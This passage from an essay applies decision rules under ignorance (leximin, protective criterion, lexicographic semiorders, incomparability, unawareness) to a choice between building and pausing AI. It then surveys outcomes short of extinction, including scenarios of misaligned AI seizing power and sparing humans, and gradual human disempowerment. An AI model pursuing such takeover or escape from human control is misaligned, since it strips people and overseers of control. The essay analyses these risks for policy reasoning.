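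Mechanisms, however, can be described at many levels of detail. A takeover could happen through hacked infrastructure, engineered disease or a slow transfer of power to machines. An outside danger could be a plague, an asteroid or a nuclear war, and plagues can be divided further by pathogen and origin. No level is obviously right, and the choice between Build and Pause depends on dividing takeovers and outside dangers at comparable levels. The number of mechanisms people can distinguish also depends on how much they have studied each danger, which is a poor guide to how much it threatens them.

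Schwarz discusses using evidence to decide how finely to divide the possibilities. The philosopher Roger White proposed that two possibilities deserve equal probability if and only if the evidence is neutral between them. Schwarz combines this with David Lewis's account of states, in which each state specifies how the things the chooser cares about depend on the chooser's actions. The chooser would keep dividing these states until the evidence favoured no part over another. Schwarz thinks the equal-probability rule might give acceptable advice on such a partition. For example, it should not produce the raven mistake, because the evidence of 1,000 black ravens is not neutral between black and white.

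Leximin would also give better results on such a partition. If the evidence made U twice as likely as O, the chooser would need two U states for every O state, and leximin would favor Pause because fewer of its states end in extinction. But the number of extinction states would now measure the probability of extinction. Schwarz similarly argues that the equal-probability rule no longer guides a chooser who lacks degrees of belief, because applying it requires that person to adopt some first. Anyone who can construct the neutral partition for Build and Pause already knows roughly how likely U is compared with O, and so is not making a decision under ignorance.

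A second remedy is for the chooser to fix the partition before looking at the options, perhaps by adopting a list of dangers that somebody drew up for another purpose. This would stop people from dividing U or O until they got the answer they wanted, which is otherwise easy to do. But the list would be no less arbitrary. Two governments could each adopt a list in good faith, one with more kinds of AI failure and the other with more kinds of outside danger. Applying leximin correctly would then lead them to opposite choices. The list would also need revising if people discovered dangers it left out.

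The third remedy is to apply leximin to many partitions and report all the results. The strictest version accepts a preference only if it holds under every way of dividing the states. If one option leads to extinction in only some of the states where the other does, and in no others, it has fewer extinction states however finely the states are divided, so the preference for it holds. If the two options lead to extinction in exactly the same states, the comparison moves up to the next-worst outcome. But if each option leads to extinction in a state where the other does not, as Build and Pause do, either one can be made to lose by dividing its own extinction state finely enough, so no preference between them holds under every partition.

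These surviving preferences are exactly the strict preferences of the protective criterion, which compares two options by whether one's set of bad states contains the other's. Barberà and colleagues mention that a chooser who refuses to count states can still make comparisons of this kind. Congar and Maniquet showed that the protective criterion also satisfies both state-splitting invariance and strong dominance, so it is a respectable criterion. But it ties Build and Pause, as maximin does.

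A more lenient chooser might consult only a few reasonable partitions and follow the majority. This raises another counting problem, because someone has to decide which partitions are reasonable and whether two similar ones should get two votes. Publishing the condition behind the results would be more informative. With the scores in the running table, leximin favours Pause if the list contains more AI extinctions than outside ones, and Build otherwise. People who disagree about the pause could then argue openly about the list, though most would soon want to know how likely each item is.

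## When catastrophes are nearly equal or cannot be compared

Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes only if the worst ones tie. A chooser facing Build and Pause therefore has to decide how extinction by uncontrollable AI compares with extinction by an outside danger such as a plague. Both score 0 in the running table, so they are exactly equal there. They might instead be so close that the difference gives no reason to prefer either. The comparison might be vague, because words like "extinction" and "catastrophe" have no precise boundaries. Or the two might be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal.

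One way to tell these relations apart is to improve one of the extinctions slightly, for example by giving everyone an extra good day beforehand.

| How the two extinctions compare | After a small improvement to one | Leximin's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal | The improved one is better | Compare the second-worst outcomes |
| Nearly equal | The difference may still be too small to count | Depends on how the chooser treats small differences |
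| Vague | It may still be unclear which is worse | Unclear |
| Incomparable | Neither need be better, and they are still not equal | None |

### Ignoring small differences

On an exact scale, a difference of a hundredth of a point between the scores of two extinctions can decide the choice between Build and Pause. An obvious remedy is to ignore differences below some threshold, such as 2 points.

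In the running table, the worst outcomes still tie at 0. The second-worst outcomes, 4 for Build and 3 for Pause, now also tie because they differ by less than 2, and Build wins at the third position by 5 to 3. If Pause's 3s become 5s, no difference reaches 2 and the options tie, although leximin without a threshold ranks Pause higher. The threshold also conflicts with strong dominance, since raising one of Build's scores by one point no longer makes Build better.

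A worse problem appears with three options. Suppose a government can develop AI fast, develop it slowly or stop, and the world can be in only one of two states.

| | Bad state | Good state |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | 0 | 9 |
| **Slow** | 1 | 6 |
| **Stop** | 2 | 3 |

Fast and Slow differ by only 1 in the bad state, so the chooser compares them in the good state and prefers Fast, 9 to 6. The chooser prefers Slow to Stop for the same reason, 6 to 3. But Fast and Stop differ by 2 in the bad state, which is enough to count, so the chooser prefers Stop to Fast, and the three preferences form a cycle.

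The psychologist Amos Tversky studied preferences of this kind under the name "lexicographic semiorder". In a semiorder, x ranks above y if and only if

f(x) > f(y) + σ

where f is a score and σ is a fixed threshold. A lexicographic semiorder makes several such comparisons in order of importance and stops at the first one that separates the options. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, give the example of a house buyer who cares most about price but would not let a few dollars decide between a good neighbourhood and a bad one. That is sensible, and so is ignoring a point between two disasters. The cycle arises because closeness is not transitive: 0 is close to 1, and 1 is close to 2, but 0 is not close to 2.

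Someone can exploit a chooser with these preferences through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the chooser holds Stop, and a broker offers to exchange it for Slow if the chooser gives up 0.1 in the good state. The chooser accepts because 5.9 is still well above 3. They give up another 0.1 to exchange Slow for Fast, which now scores 8.8 in the good state. They then give up a third 0.1 to return to Stop, which is 2 points better in the bad state. They now have the policy they started with, but it scores 2.7 in the good state instead of 3, and the broker can begin again.

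A legislature might vote on AI policies two at a time. If its members followed the threshold rule, the policy introduced last would win, so whoever set the order of voting would decide the policy. If the first vote were between Slow and Stop, Slow would win and then lose to Fast. If the first vote were between Fast and Slow, Fast would win and then lose to Stop.

Manzini and Mariotti propose a procedure that can select an option even from a cycle. It applies each criterion in turn to the whole menu, eliminating every option that falls too far short of another. With the three policies, it first eliminates Fast, whose worst outcome is 2 points below Stop's. It then eliminates Stop, which scores 3 to Slow's 6. But if Stop had not been on the menu, the procedure would have eliminated Slow and selected Fast. Adding Stop therefore changes the choice between Fast and Slow, even though Stop itself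 is not chosen. This violates the independence condition in Maskin's list of axioms for leximin.

Rounding works better than a threshold. If the chooser puts 0 and 1 on one level, 2 and 3 on the next, and so on, Stop ranks first, Fast second and Slow third, with no cycle. But the difference between 1 and 2 then outweighs everything in the good state, while the equally large difference between 0 and 1 is ignored. A coarse scale helps only if each level beats the one below it. Manzini and Mariotti construct a cycle from criteria that grade options only as good, neutral or bad, where good beats bad but neutral neither beats nor loses to either.

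### Stefánsson's trilemma

Vague boundaries produce cycles in much the same way. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, makes this case against a model that gives lexical priority to lowering the probability of catastrophe. The model needs a harm threshold, which separates catastrophic outcomes from the rest. According to Stefánsson, anyone who uses it must accept one of three results:

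- the smallest possible difference in value can have extreme consequences;
- the model permits choices that run in a cycle;
- the model leads to paralysis, where the chooser may not choose any of the available options.

Stefánsson's main example is a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown early in a pandemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 additional patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999, and it judges that the economic gain from staying open outweighs that harm. Then a maverick whom everyone considers the least reliable expert predicts 10,000, just one more patient than the others' maximum. Because the maverick might be right, the model now implies that no economic gain can justify staying open.

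A defender might reply that the number matters because hospitals have only 9,999 intensive-care beds. Stefánsson answers that with 10,000 patients, only one would go without a bed. That would be tragic, but it can hardly explain why some gain justifies risking 9,999 patients and no gain justifies risking 10,000.

The natural response is that the threshold is vague, so one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. In a long series of policies, each with one more patient than the last and enough extra economic gain to make up for it, the government should then prefer each policy to the one before. But the last policy is definitely catastrophic and the first definitely is not, so the government should also prefer the first to the last, which makes its preferences cyclic.

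In part of the series, it may be indeterminate whether the next policy is better. If the government may choose either policy there, it can still go round the cycle. If it may choose neither, it is paralysed. If it is indeterminate what the government may choose, the same question arises again.

Stefánsson accepts that human extinction may be different, because almost going extinct may differ in kind from going extinct, with no series of small steps between them. But the problem returns when the steps are small increases in the probability of extinction. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that it would create a black hole and destroy humanity. Stefánsson thinks they were almost certainly wrong, but not with probability 1. If any chance of extinction outweighs all benefits, the experiment should not have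 gone ahead. If people may ignore sufficiently small chances, one more dissenting professor could push the chance just over the limit. And if the limit is vague, a series of offers, each slightly riskier and slightly more profitable than the last, produces another cycle.

Leximin with exact scores leads to the first result, in which the smallest difference between worst outcomes outweighs everything else. This happens at every point on the scale, whereas the model Stefánsson criticises has a single cut-off. If the government scored outcomes first by the number of patients, leximin would forbid even one extra patient in the worst case for the sake of the economy. But leximin's ranking is complete and transitive, so it never cycles and never leaves the chooser without an option. Adding a threshold for small differences leads to the second result, a cycle, as Fast, Slow and Stop show. Refusing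 to choose until the comparison is clear leads to the third, where the chooser has no option left.

The collider example matters for leximin even though leximin doesn't use probabilities, because the chooser must still decide which states are credible enough to list. If a black hole is on the list, leximin forbids the experiment however unlikely the black hole is, as long as everyone survives in every state if the experiment isn't run. To exclude far-fetched states, the chooser needs a threshold for credibility, which will be either sharp or vague.

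Stefánsson quotes a defence of the model by its proponents, Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches. They argue that people facing a possible catastrophe often lack the precise probabilities and values that ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires, so a lexical model may serve them better even if it isn't quite right in theory. Stefánsson agrees that this may justify using the model in practice. The same defence works for leximin when one worst case is clearly worse than another, but not for Build and Pause, because leximin is most sensitive to errors when the worst cases tie.

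### When neither worst case is better

Suppose AI would kill everyone painlessly but destroy all other life, while a plague would kill everyone slowly but spare the animals and forests. Someone who cares about both suffering and the survival of other species may have no way of weighing one against the other. They then don't prefer either extinction, but they aren't indifferent between them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, call this a preferential gap.

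The sweetening test distinguishes a gap from indifference. If extinction by plague and extinction by AI were exactly equal, an extra good day before the plague would make the plague better. If there is a gap between them, the extra day might not make it better. Francis and Gustafsson give the example of someone who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet. Law pays better and poetry is more fulfilling, and raising either salary by a dollar wouldn't make the decision easier.

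When two extinctions are tied, the chooser can substitute one for the other without making an option better or worse. Both options then contain the same extinction, and separability allows the chooser to set it aside and compare the second-worst outcomes. A gap does not permit this substitution, and treating it as a tie leads to a cycle.

| | Worst outcome | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **First plan** | Extinction by plague, after an extra good day | 3 |
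| **Second plan** | Extinction by AI | 4 |
| **Third plan** | Extinction by plague | 5 |

If gaps count as ties, the second plan beats the first by 4 to 3 and the third beats the second by 5 to 4. But the first plan beats the third, because its worst outcome includes the extra day. The chooser's preferences therefore form a cycle, as they do for someone who ignores small differences.

Francis and Gustafsson find a cycle even among gambles that offer the same outcomes. Let A and B be two outcomes with a gap between them, and let A+ be a slightly better version of A that still has a gap with B. There are three states, each with probability 1/3.

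| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G1** | A+ | B | A |
| **G2** | A | A+ | B |
| **G3** | B | A | A+ |

If a state counts as neutral whenever neither outcome in it is preferable, G1 beats G2 because of the first state, G2 beats G3 because of the second, and G3 beats G1 because of the third. Francis and Gustafsson regard such cyclic preferences as irrational, citing a money-pump argument, and conclude that a gap is not a reason to treat a state as neutral. Money-pump arguments against incomplete preferences also exist, but they need more assumptions.

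Two gambles can sometimes be compared even when there is a gap between their possible outcomes. Suppose one gamble gives A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails, and another gives B+ on heads and A+ on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the second gamble's outcome is not preferable to the first's. Francis and Gustafsson nevertheless argue that a rational chooser must prefer the second gamble, because it offers improved versions of the same outcomes with the same chances.

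Part of Francis and Gustafsson's argument uses an apple, an orange and poison. Poison is worse than either fruit in every respect. A chooser should therefore be indifferent between getting the apple on heads and poison on tails, and getting them the other way round. The same is true of the orange and poison. Francis and Gustafsson prove from transitivity and a form of separability that the chooser must then also be indifferent about which fruit comes with heads and which with tails, even if they can't compare the two fruits. Exchanging the outcomes therefore makes a gamble neither better nor worse, and the improvements make the second gamble better.

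Under ignorance there is no fair coin, but symmetry would permit the same exchange. If Build and Pause could each lead to both kinds of extinction, the chooser could use this exchange to match each extinction with its own kind. In the running table, however, only Build risks extinction by AI and only Pause risks extinction by the outside danger. If there is a gap between the two, nothing in Pause matches Build's worst outcome, so leximin never reaches the second position, where Build is ahead 4 to 3.

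### Precaution without complete comparisons

Some defenders of the precautionary principle have welcomed incomparability. Peterson proved in 2006 that several versions of the principle conflict with other plausible conditions on choice. Thomas Boyer-Kassem objected that these proofs assume a chooser can compare all outcomes, which is doubtful in the cases where people most want precaution. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflicts remain without a complete ranking of outcomes or of probabilities. The theorems assume only that the chooser finds at least one option acceptable in every set of options.

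The first theorem concerns the following principle. If one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, it is unacceptable when both are available. If they are equally likely to do so, both are acceptable. Stewart proves that this principle conflicts with covariance, which says that if an option is changed by swapping a likelier bad outcome with a less likely better one, only the changed option is acceptable in a choice between the two.

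Suppose two policies each carry a 30 percent risk of extinction. The first carries a 20 percent risk of an agonising extinction and a 10 percent risk of a painless one, and the second reverses these figures. The precautionary principle permits either policy because the total risks are equal, but covariance permits only the second. Stewart notes that a defender might drop the second part of the principle and let other considerations decide between equally risky options. Any lexical rule with a tie-breaker already does this, so the first theorem does little to undermine such rules.

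Stewart's second theorem uses a weaker precautionary principle. The principle applies when each of two options has exactly one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is preferable to the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one option is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, the principle rules it out. Stewart proves that the principle is inconsistent with even a minimal willingness to make trade-offs, which requires only that the much riskier option is still acceptable in at least one pair of options with the same possible outcomes.

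The proof is short because the trade-off condition describes a case that the principle forbids. Someone who gives catastrophe lexical priority will reject the condition, but the theorem shows that they cannot allow even one such pair of options. They also cannot avoid the conflict by claiming that catastrophes are incomparable. Both options in the pair risk the same catastrophe, so the conflict would arise even if the principle applied only to catastrophes that are exactly equal.

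Both theorems matter to a chooser who finds the worst cases tied or incomparable and wants to use likelihoods instead. Neither applies directly to leximin under ignorance, which does not use likelihoods.

### Whether anyone can rank pausing against continuing

In a series of posts in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argued that an impartial altruist cannot rank pausing AI against continuing to develop it. An impartial altruist gives weight to everyone whom a choice affects, however far away they are in space or time. In DiGiovanni's argument, each complete possible future has a definite value, so the problem is not a gap between two disasters. It is that people have not thought of many of the possible consequences of their actions and can describe the others only in vague terms. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

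1. Given unawareness, any single assignment of probabilities would be arbitrary, so the chooser should use a whole set of them.
2. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every assignment in the set (the maximality rule).
3. Pausing does better than continuing under some of these assignments and worse under others.
4. The altruist therefore has no justification for preferring either option, and none for being indifferent.

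The last step relies on the sweetening test. Suppose someone can't tell whether a pause would do more good than harm, and counts the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter calling for one as slight evidence in its favour. If they thought the good and harm were exactly equal, 40,000 signatures would lead them to favour the pause. DiGiovanni thinks the extra signatures should leave them as undecided as before.

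An example in the series, about research on keeping AI systems under control, shows how easily such estimates change sign. Suppose the research makes a future under rogue AI 2 percentage points less likely and a future under benevolent human control 1 point more likely. If the rogue-AI future is worth 0.7 and the human one is worth 2, the research does good overall. If the human future is worth only 0.2, the research does harm overall. DiGiovanni considers both values for the human future plausible and thinks any way of weighing them would be arbitrary.

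In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argued from the maximality rule that many of the priorities effective altruists propose are hard to justify. DiGiovanni acknowledges in *Should you go with your best guess?* that the rule permits a very wide range of actions when beliefs are very imprecise, but thinks the fault lies with the ambition of improving the whole future impartially rather than with the rule.

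Leximin does not use expected values, so it avoids the second step, but unawareness still affects the scores. The 4 in the running table stands for every future in which AI averts the outside danger, and in some of those futures another disaster nobody has thought of may follow. If the chooser scores each cell by the worst future it could contain, every cell becomes 0, and Build and Pause tie at every position. If they score each cell by a typical future, they need some idea of which futures are typical, which DiGiovanni doubts anyone has.

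Two of the strongest replies came from the August 2026 competition on cluelessness. Both concern expected values, so applying them to Build and Pause means treating the scores as amounts. Suppose the chooser's set contains two probability assignments. Suppose also that there is a third option, Cap, which allows AI development up to a fixed limit and scores 2 in U, 0 in O and 4 in N. Leximin ranks Cap last because its second-worst outcome is 2.

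| Expected value | U 20%, O 40%, N 40% | U 70%, O 10%, N 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| **Pause** | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| **Cap** | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| **Build with probability 1/4, otherwise Pause** | 2.25 | 2.375 |

Under the maximality rule, none of the three original options is better than another. Elliott Thornley's winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), discusses options like Cap, which is best under neither assignment. Under standard assumptions, some random mixture of other options always has a higher expected value than such an option under every assignment. Here the mixture in the last row beats Cap in both columns, so the altruist can justify at least one preference, contrary to DiGiovanni's conclusion.

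It seems odd to have to prefer a mixture of Build and Pause to Cap when neither Build nor Pause is preferable to Cap. Thornley concedes that this seems odd but argues that anyone who rejects the preference must give up one of three plausible principles. But the argument provides no ranking of Build and Pause, since each is the best option under one of the assignments. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, also thought that being best under a single assignment is very weak support for choosing an option. In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published with the results, Clifton gave the example of continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company, which might be the best choice under one assignment and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause.

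Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), which shared second place, does rank Build against Pause. Vinding objects that under the maximality rule a single dissenting assignment can turn a clear preference into no preference at all. That is much like the first result in Stefánsson's trilemma. Vinding suggests that justification comes in degrees, and one of the proposed measures compares the midpoints of the two options' ranges of expected value:

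(midpoint of first − midpoint of second) ÷ (half the width of first range + half the width of second)

Build's expected value ranges from 1.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 2.5. Pause's ranges from 1.8 to 2.7, with a midpoint of 2.25. The measure is the difference between the midpoints divided by the sum of the ranges' half-widths, which is 0.25 ÷ 1.55, or about 0.16 in favour of Build. It would be more than 1 if Build's whole range lay above Pause's.

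This lets a chooser act on a slight advantage without treating it as decisive. But the midpoints depend on the most extreme assignments in the set, and Clifton doubts that anyone can say where the set ends. The measure also has another technical fault. Clifton would look for a variant that avoids it, but the most promising candidate produces cycles. The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, said the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

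Stewart discusses another way to choose between incomparable options that combines trade-offs with caution. The chooser keeps only the options that are best under at least one assignment in the set, then selects the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Among Build, Pause and Cap, this eliminates Cap, although its lowest expected value, 2.0, is the highest of the three. Pause then beats Build by 1.8 to 1.4. The result depends on which assignments the chooser has ruled out. If they have ruled out none, the set includes one assignment that makes U certain and another that makes O certain, so Build and Pause both have a lowest expected value of 0 and tie, as they did under maximin.

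## What the second-worst outcomes of building and of pausing might be

In the running table, Build leads either to extinction or to outcomes scored 4 and 5, with nothing in between. That leaves out a great deal that could go wrong. Even people who put a number on the chance of AI "doom" don't all mean extinction. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, some also count the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Once leximin has set one extinction against the other, it compares outcomes like these, and the worst of them on each side can settle the choice. (An outcome worse than extinction, such as a future of endless suffering, would change the first comparison instead.)

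### What building could bring short of extinction

An AI system that took power from people might not kill them all. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers what would happen if misaligned systems seized effectively all power. Their industry might boil the oceans or strip the planet for materials, which would kill everyone unless the systems protected them. Protecting people would probably slow the systems' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Systems with even a slight concern for people might therefore keep them alive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined earth. The argument is weaker if several systems are competing and none can risk a delay. Greenblatt's rough guess is that a takeover would cause extinction about a quarter of the time.

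The survivors would have permanently lost control. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) compares their position to that of giant pandas, which people have chosen to conserve. Whether this happens depends heavily on the choice between Build and Pause, because someone must first build the system that people lose control of. After a pause, it could happen only if the pause failed.

People could also lose control without any system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. In the US, labour receives about 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI does most work more cheaply, firms that keep human workers lose out to firms that don't, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes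 on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making the change harder to reverse.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of disempowerment, which a chooser might score very differently. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as they do now or better, but they no longer direct the economy or the culture. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford necessities.

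It is harder to say how far gradual disempowerment depends on building more capable AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A pause would break that assumption. But companies and governments could still use existing systems to replace more and more people, so a pause might only slow disempowerment or limit how far it goes.

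AI could also stay under human control, but with very few people controlling it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that on the current path a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled economic and military power. With sufficiently capable AI, they might not need the soldiers, officials and workers whom past dictators depended on and who could refuse to cooperate.

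How bad a permanent dictatorship would be depends on what the rulers wanted. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that its value could lie anywhere between the best and worst possible futures. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview of its AI governance research, judges authoritarian rule somewhat more likely if the US government races for superintelligence than if it leaves development to companies. Pausing doesn't remove the danger. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military and make a coup more likely.

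Finally, civilization might collapse but leave survivors. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen or attack essential infrastructure, or rival states might go to war over the technology. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes a study of whether AI could kill everyone by such means. His team concluded that firing all the nuclear warheads in the world, more than 12,000, would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought that a combination of engineered pathogens, or a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases, could kill everyone or nearly everyone.

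Collapse depends less on the choice between building and pausing than a takeover does. Nuclear weapons already exist, and people may learn to make worse pathogens without more advanced AI. Building could add to these dangers or help people defend against them.

### What pausing could bring short of extinction

A pause might never end. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, want their proposed treaty to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. Bostrom describes how a temporary halt could become permanent. The campaign for the halt might make the idea of superintelligence unacceptable. Or, whenever the date for restarting came, the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer. They would seldom be very old or very ill, so they would have little to lose from another delay, and their successors could reason the same way. Competition would normally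 end these delays, but a single global authority would have no competitors. Permanent stagnation of this kind depends strongly on choosing Pause.

Enforcing the halt could also require a repressive regime. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training an AI system with more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit below what several existing models needed. It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are advanced AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Governments would watch the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the current path carries far greater authoritarian risk. They advocate a halt, and their comparison assumes that an unregulated race would end with a small group controlling superintelligence.

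Bostrom warned in 2013 that a global system strong enough to suppress dangerous knowledge could lead to permanent repression. Constant surveillance and drugs that alter people's thinking might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. The risk depends partly on when the pause begins. MIRI considers it relatively low if many countries build the means of enforcement together, and more severe if one country has already gained a decisive advantage.

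Countries might go to war over a halt to AI development. Scher and colleagues would enforce an agreement first with diplomacy and sanctions, but would let members take further measures to disrupt a forbidden project. A country might see an attack on its data centres as an act of war, and Bostrom adds that accusations of cheating could start a conflict even if nobody had cheated. A race to build AI could also lead to war if one country feared another was about to gain a permanent advantage and struck first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals can cooperate, as they did during the Cold War, and that verification and enforcement make cheating less attractive. War is therefore a candidate for the second-worst outcome of both building and pausing, and its place among the outcomes of pausing depends on the details of the agreement.

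A pause could also drive development into secret projects run by less careful people. Scher and colleagues identify two main threats: countries outside the agreement and covert state projects inside it. Better algorithms would make such projects easier to hide, so they would restrict research as well as chips. By the estimate they use, the computation needed for a given level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 59,000 times fewer.

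Secret development can reverse the leximin ranking because it brings Build's outcomes into Pause's list. Suppose we divide U into a state where the pause holds and a state where somebody secretly builds uncontrollable AI. Build scores 0 in both, while Pause scores 3 in the first and 0 in the second. The sorted lists are 0, 0, 4, 5 for Build and 0, 0, 3, 3 for Pause, so Build wins under leximin. If the pause held in both states, Pause would win, as it did when takeover and misuse were listed separately.

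The remaining danger is a pandemic or nuclear war that better AI might have prevented. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, includes powerful weapons, engineered biology and environmental damage among the threats people create. Bostrom thinks aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars as well as counter new bioweapons. In the running table, the danger in O kills everyone, but Vermeer's findings suggest that a version with survivors is at least as credible. Only the disasters that AI would have averted count against Pause in particular. A pause would also prevent the disasters people would have caused with more advanced AI.

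Strict global enforcement of a pause makes secret development harder, but it makes permanent stagnation and repression more likely. Loose enforcement does the reverse, so trying to design a better pause may replace one second-worst outcome with another.

### Lost potential and the lives of people now alive

Ranking these outcomes requires a standard of value, and reasonable standards disagree about which are close to extinction. Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, which means productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable level:

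- human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches it;
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches it but can realise only a small part of the value that was possible;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Bostrom sets the fourth class aside for practical purposes, because people today can do little about it except help humanity reach maturity in good condition. Whether a future belongs in the first or second class depends only on what happens, but whether it belongs in the third or fourth also depends on what is valuable.

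| Outcome | Bostrom's class | By lost potential | By the welfare of people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control with survivors | Flawed realization | Close to extinction | Anywhere from terrible to comfortable |
| Comfortable disempowerment | Flawed realization | Close to extinction | Good |
| Permanent rule by a small group | Usually flawed realization | Depends on the rulers' aims | Depends on how they treat people |
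| Collapse and full recovery | None | A delay | Close to extinction |
| Collapse without recovery | Permanent stagnation | Close to extinction | Close to extinction |
| Comfortable permanent halt | Permanent stagnation | Close to extinction | Similar to life today |
| Repressive permanent halt | Permanent stagnation | Close to extinction | Bad |

Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how much the standards differ. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second ends human history. Leximin ignores the size of these differences, but the standards also rank outcomes in different orders. A war that kills 99 percent of people is far worse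 than a comfortable halt that never ends when judged by the welfare of people now alive, but better when judged by lost potential, provided the survivors rebuild and eventually reach technological maturity.

A permanent ban on superintelligence may not always amount to stagnation. By Bostrom's definition, a civilization is mature if it can develop the relevant technologies quickly and easily, even if it chooses not to use them. A society that knew how to build superintelligence safely but chose not to could therefore still be mature. A treaty that stopped the research itself would be more likely to prevent maturity.

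We can test the effect on leximin by adding a fourth state, L, to the running table. In L, any advanced AI that people build escapes their control but leaves them alive. Suppose also that the pause is permanent and holds, so Pause has the same outcome in U, N and L. Surviving the outside danger with AI's help still scores 4, and having controllable AI still scores 5.

| Standard | Build in L | Permanent halt | Build, sorted | Pause, sorted | Leximin chooses |
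|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost potential, with every existential catastrophe scored 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Build |
| Lost potential, with the catastrophes ranked | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0, 2, 2, 2 | Pause |
| Welfare of people now alive, if AI treats them badly | 1 | 3 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | Pause |
| Welfare of people now alive, if AI treats them well | 4 | 3 | 0, 4, 4, 5 | 0, 3, 3, 3 | Build |

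In the first row, a permanent halt is as bad as extinction, so every possible outcome of Pause is that bad. Build ranks higher because some of its possible outcomes are good.

The second row uses the same standard but ranks one catastrophe above another. A comfortable halt might still allow the 10^16 future lives on earth in Bostrom's most conservative estimate. A small population that AI kept alive would have far fewer descendants, so the halt scores higher and leximin switches to Pause. Both outcomes still lose nearly all the potential value by this standard, because Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of human life, about 10^16 times the total in those 10^16 lives. Someone who thinks the machines could live valuable lives might score loss of control above a halt, and leximin would then return to Build.

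The last two rows differ only in what AI would do with people after taking control, which nobody can predict with confidence. The welfare standard also leaves room for dispute about the halt. In a 2026 paper, Bostrom calls this standard the "person-affecting" perspective and uses it to model when to launch superintelligence. In his models, the roughly 170,000 deaths every day count against waiting, since superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. On that view, even a comfortable halt deprives people now alive of much longer lives.

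Counting lost potential can even break the tie between the worst outcomes. Bostrom's 2013 paper defines "humanity" as all intelligent life that originates on earth, not just our species. If AI killed everyone but then built its own advanced civilization, that would be a flawed realization rather than extinction. A chooser who saw some value in such a civilization would score Build's outcome in U slightly above Pause's outcome in O, where no successor is left. Under leximin, the chooser would then pick Build without comparing the second-worst outcomes.

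### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

How a catastrophe happens also affects which outcome is second-worst. Kate Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden disaster, such as nuclear war, that an agent or a group acting together has the power to cause. An accumulative risk grows as many connected systems weaken, until an event they could once have withstood makes them collapse.

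Vredenburgh models the second kind on a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. For a long time, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so nothing went wrong and nothing prompted stricter rules. Once reserves fell low enough, a shock could spread through the whole system. AI could make society fragile in a similar way if governments, armies and companies all came to rely on it without adequate safeguards.

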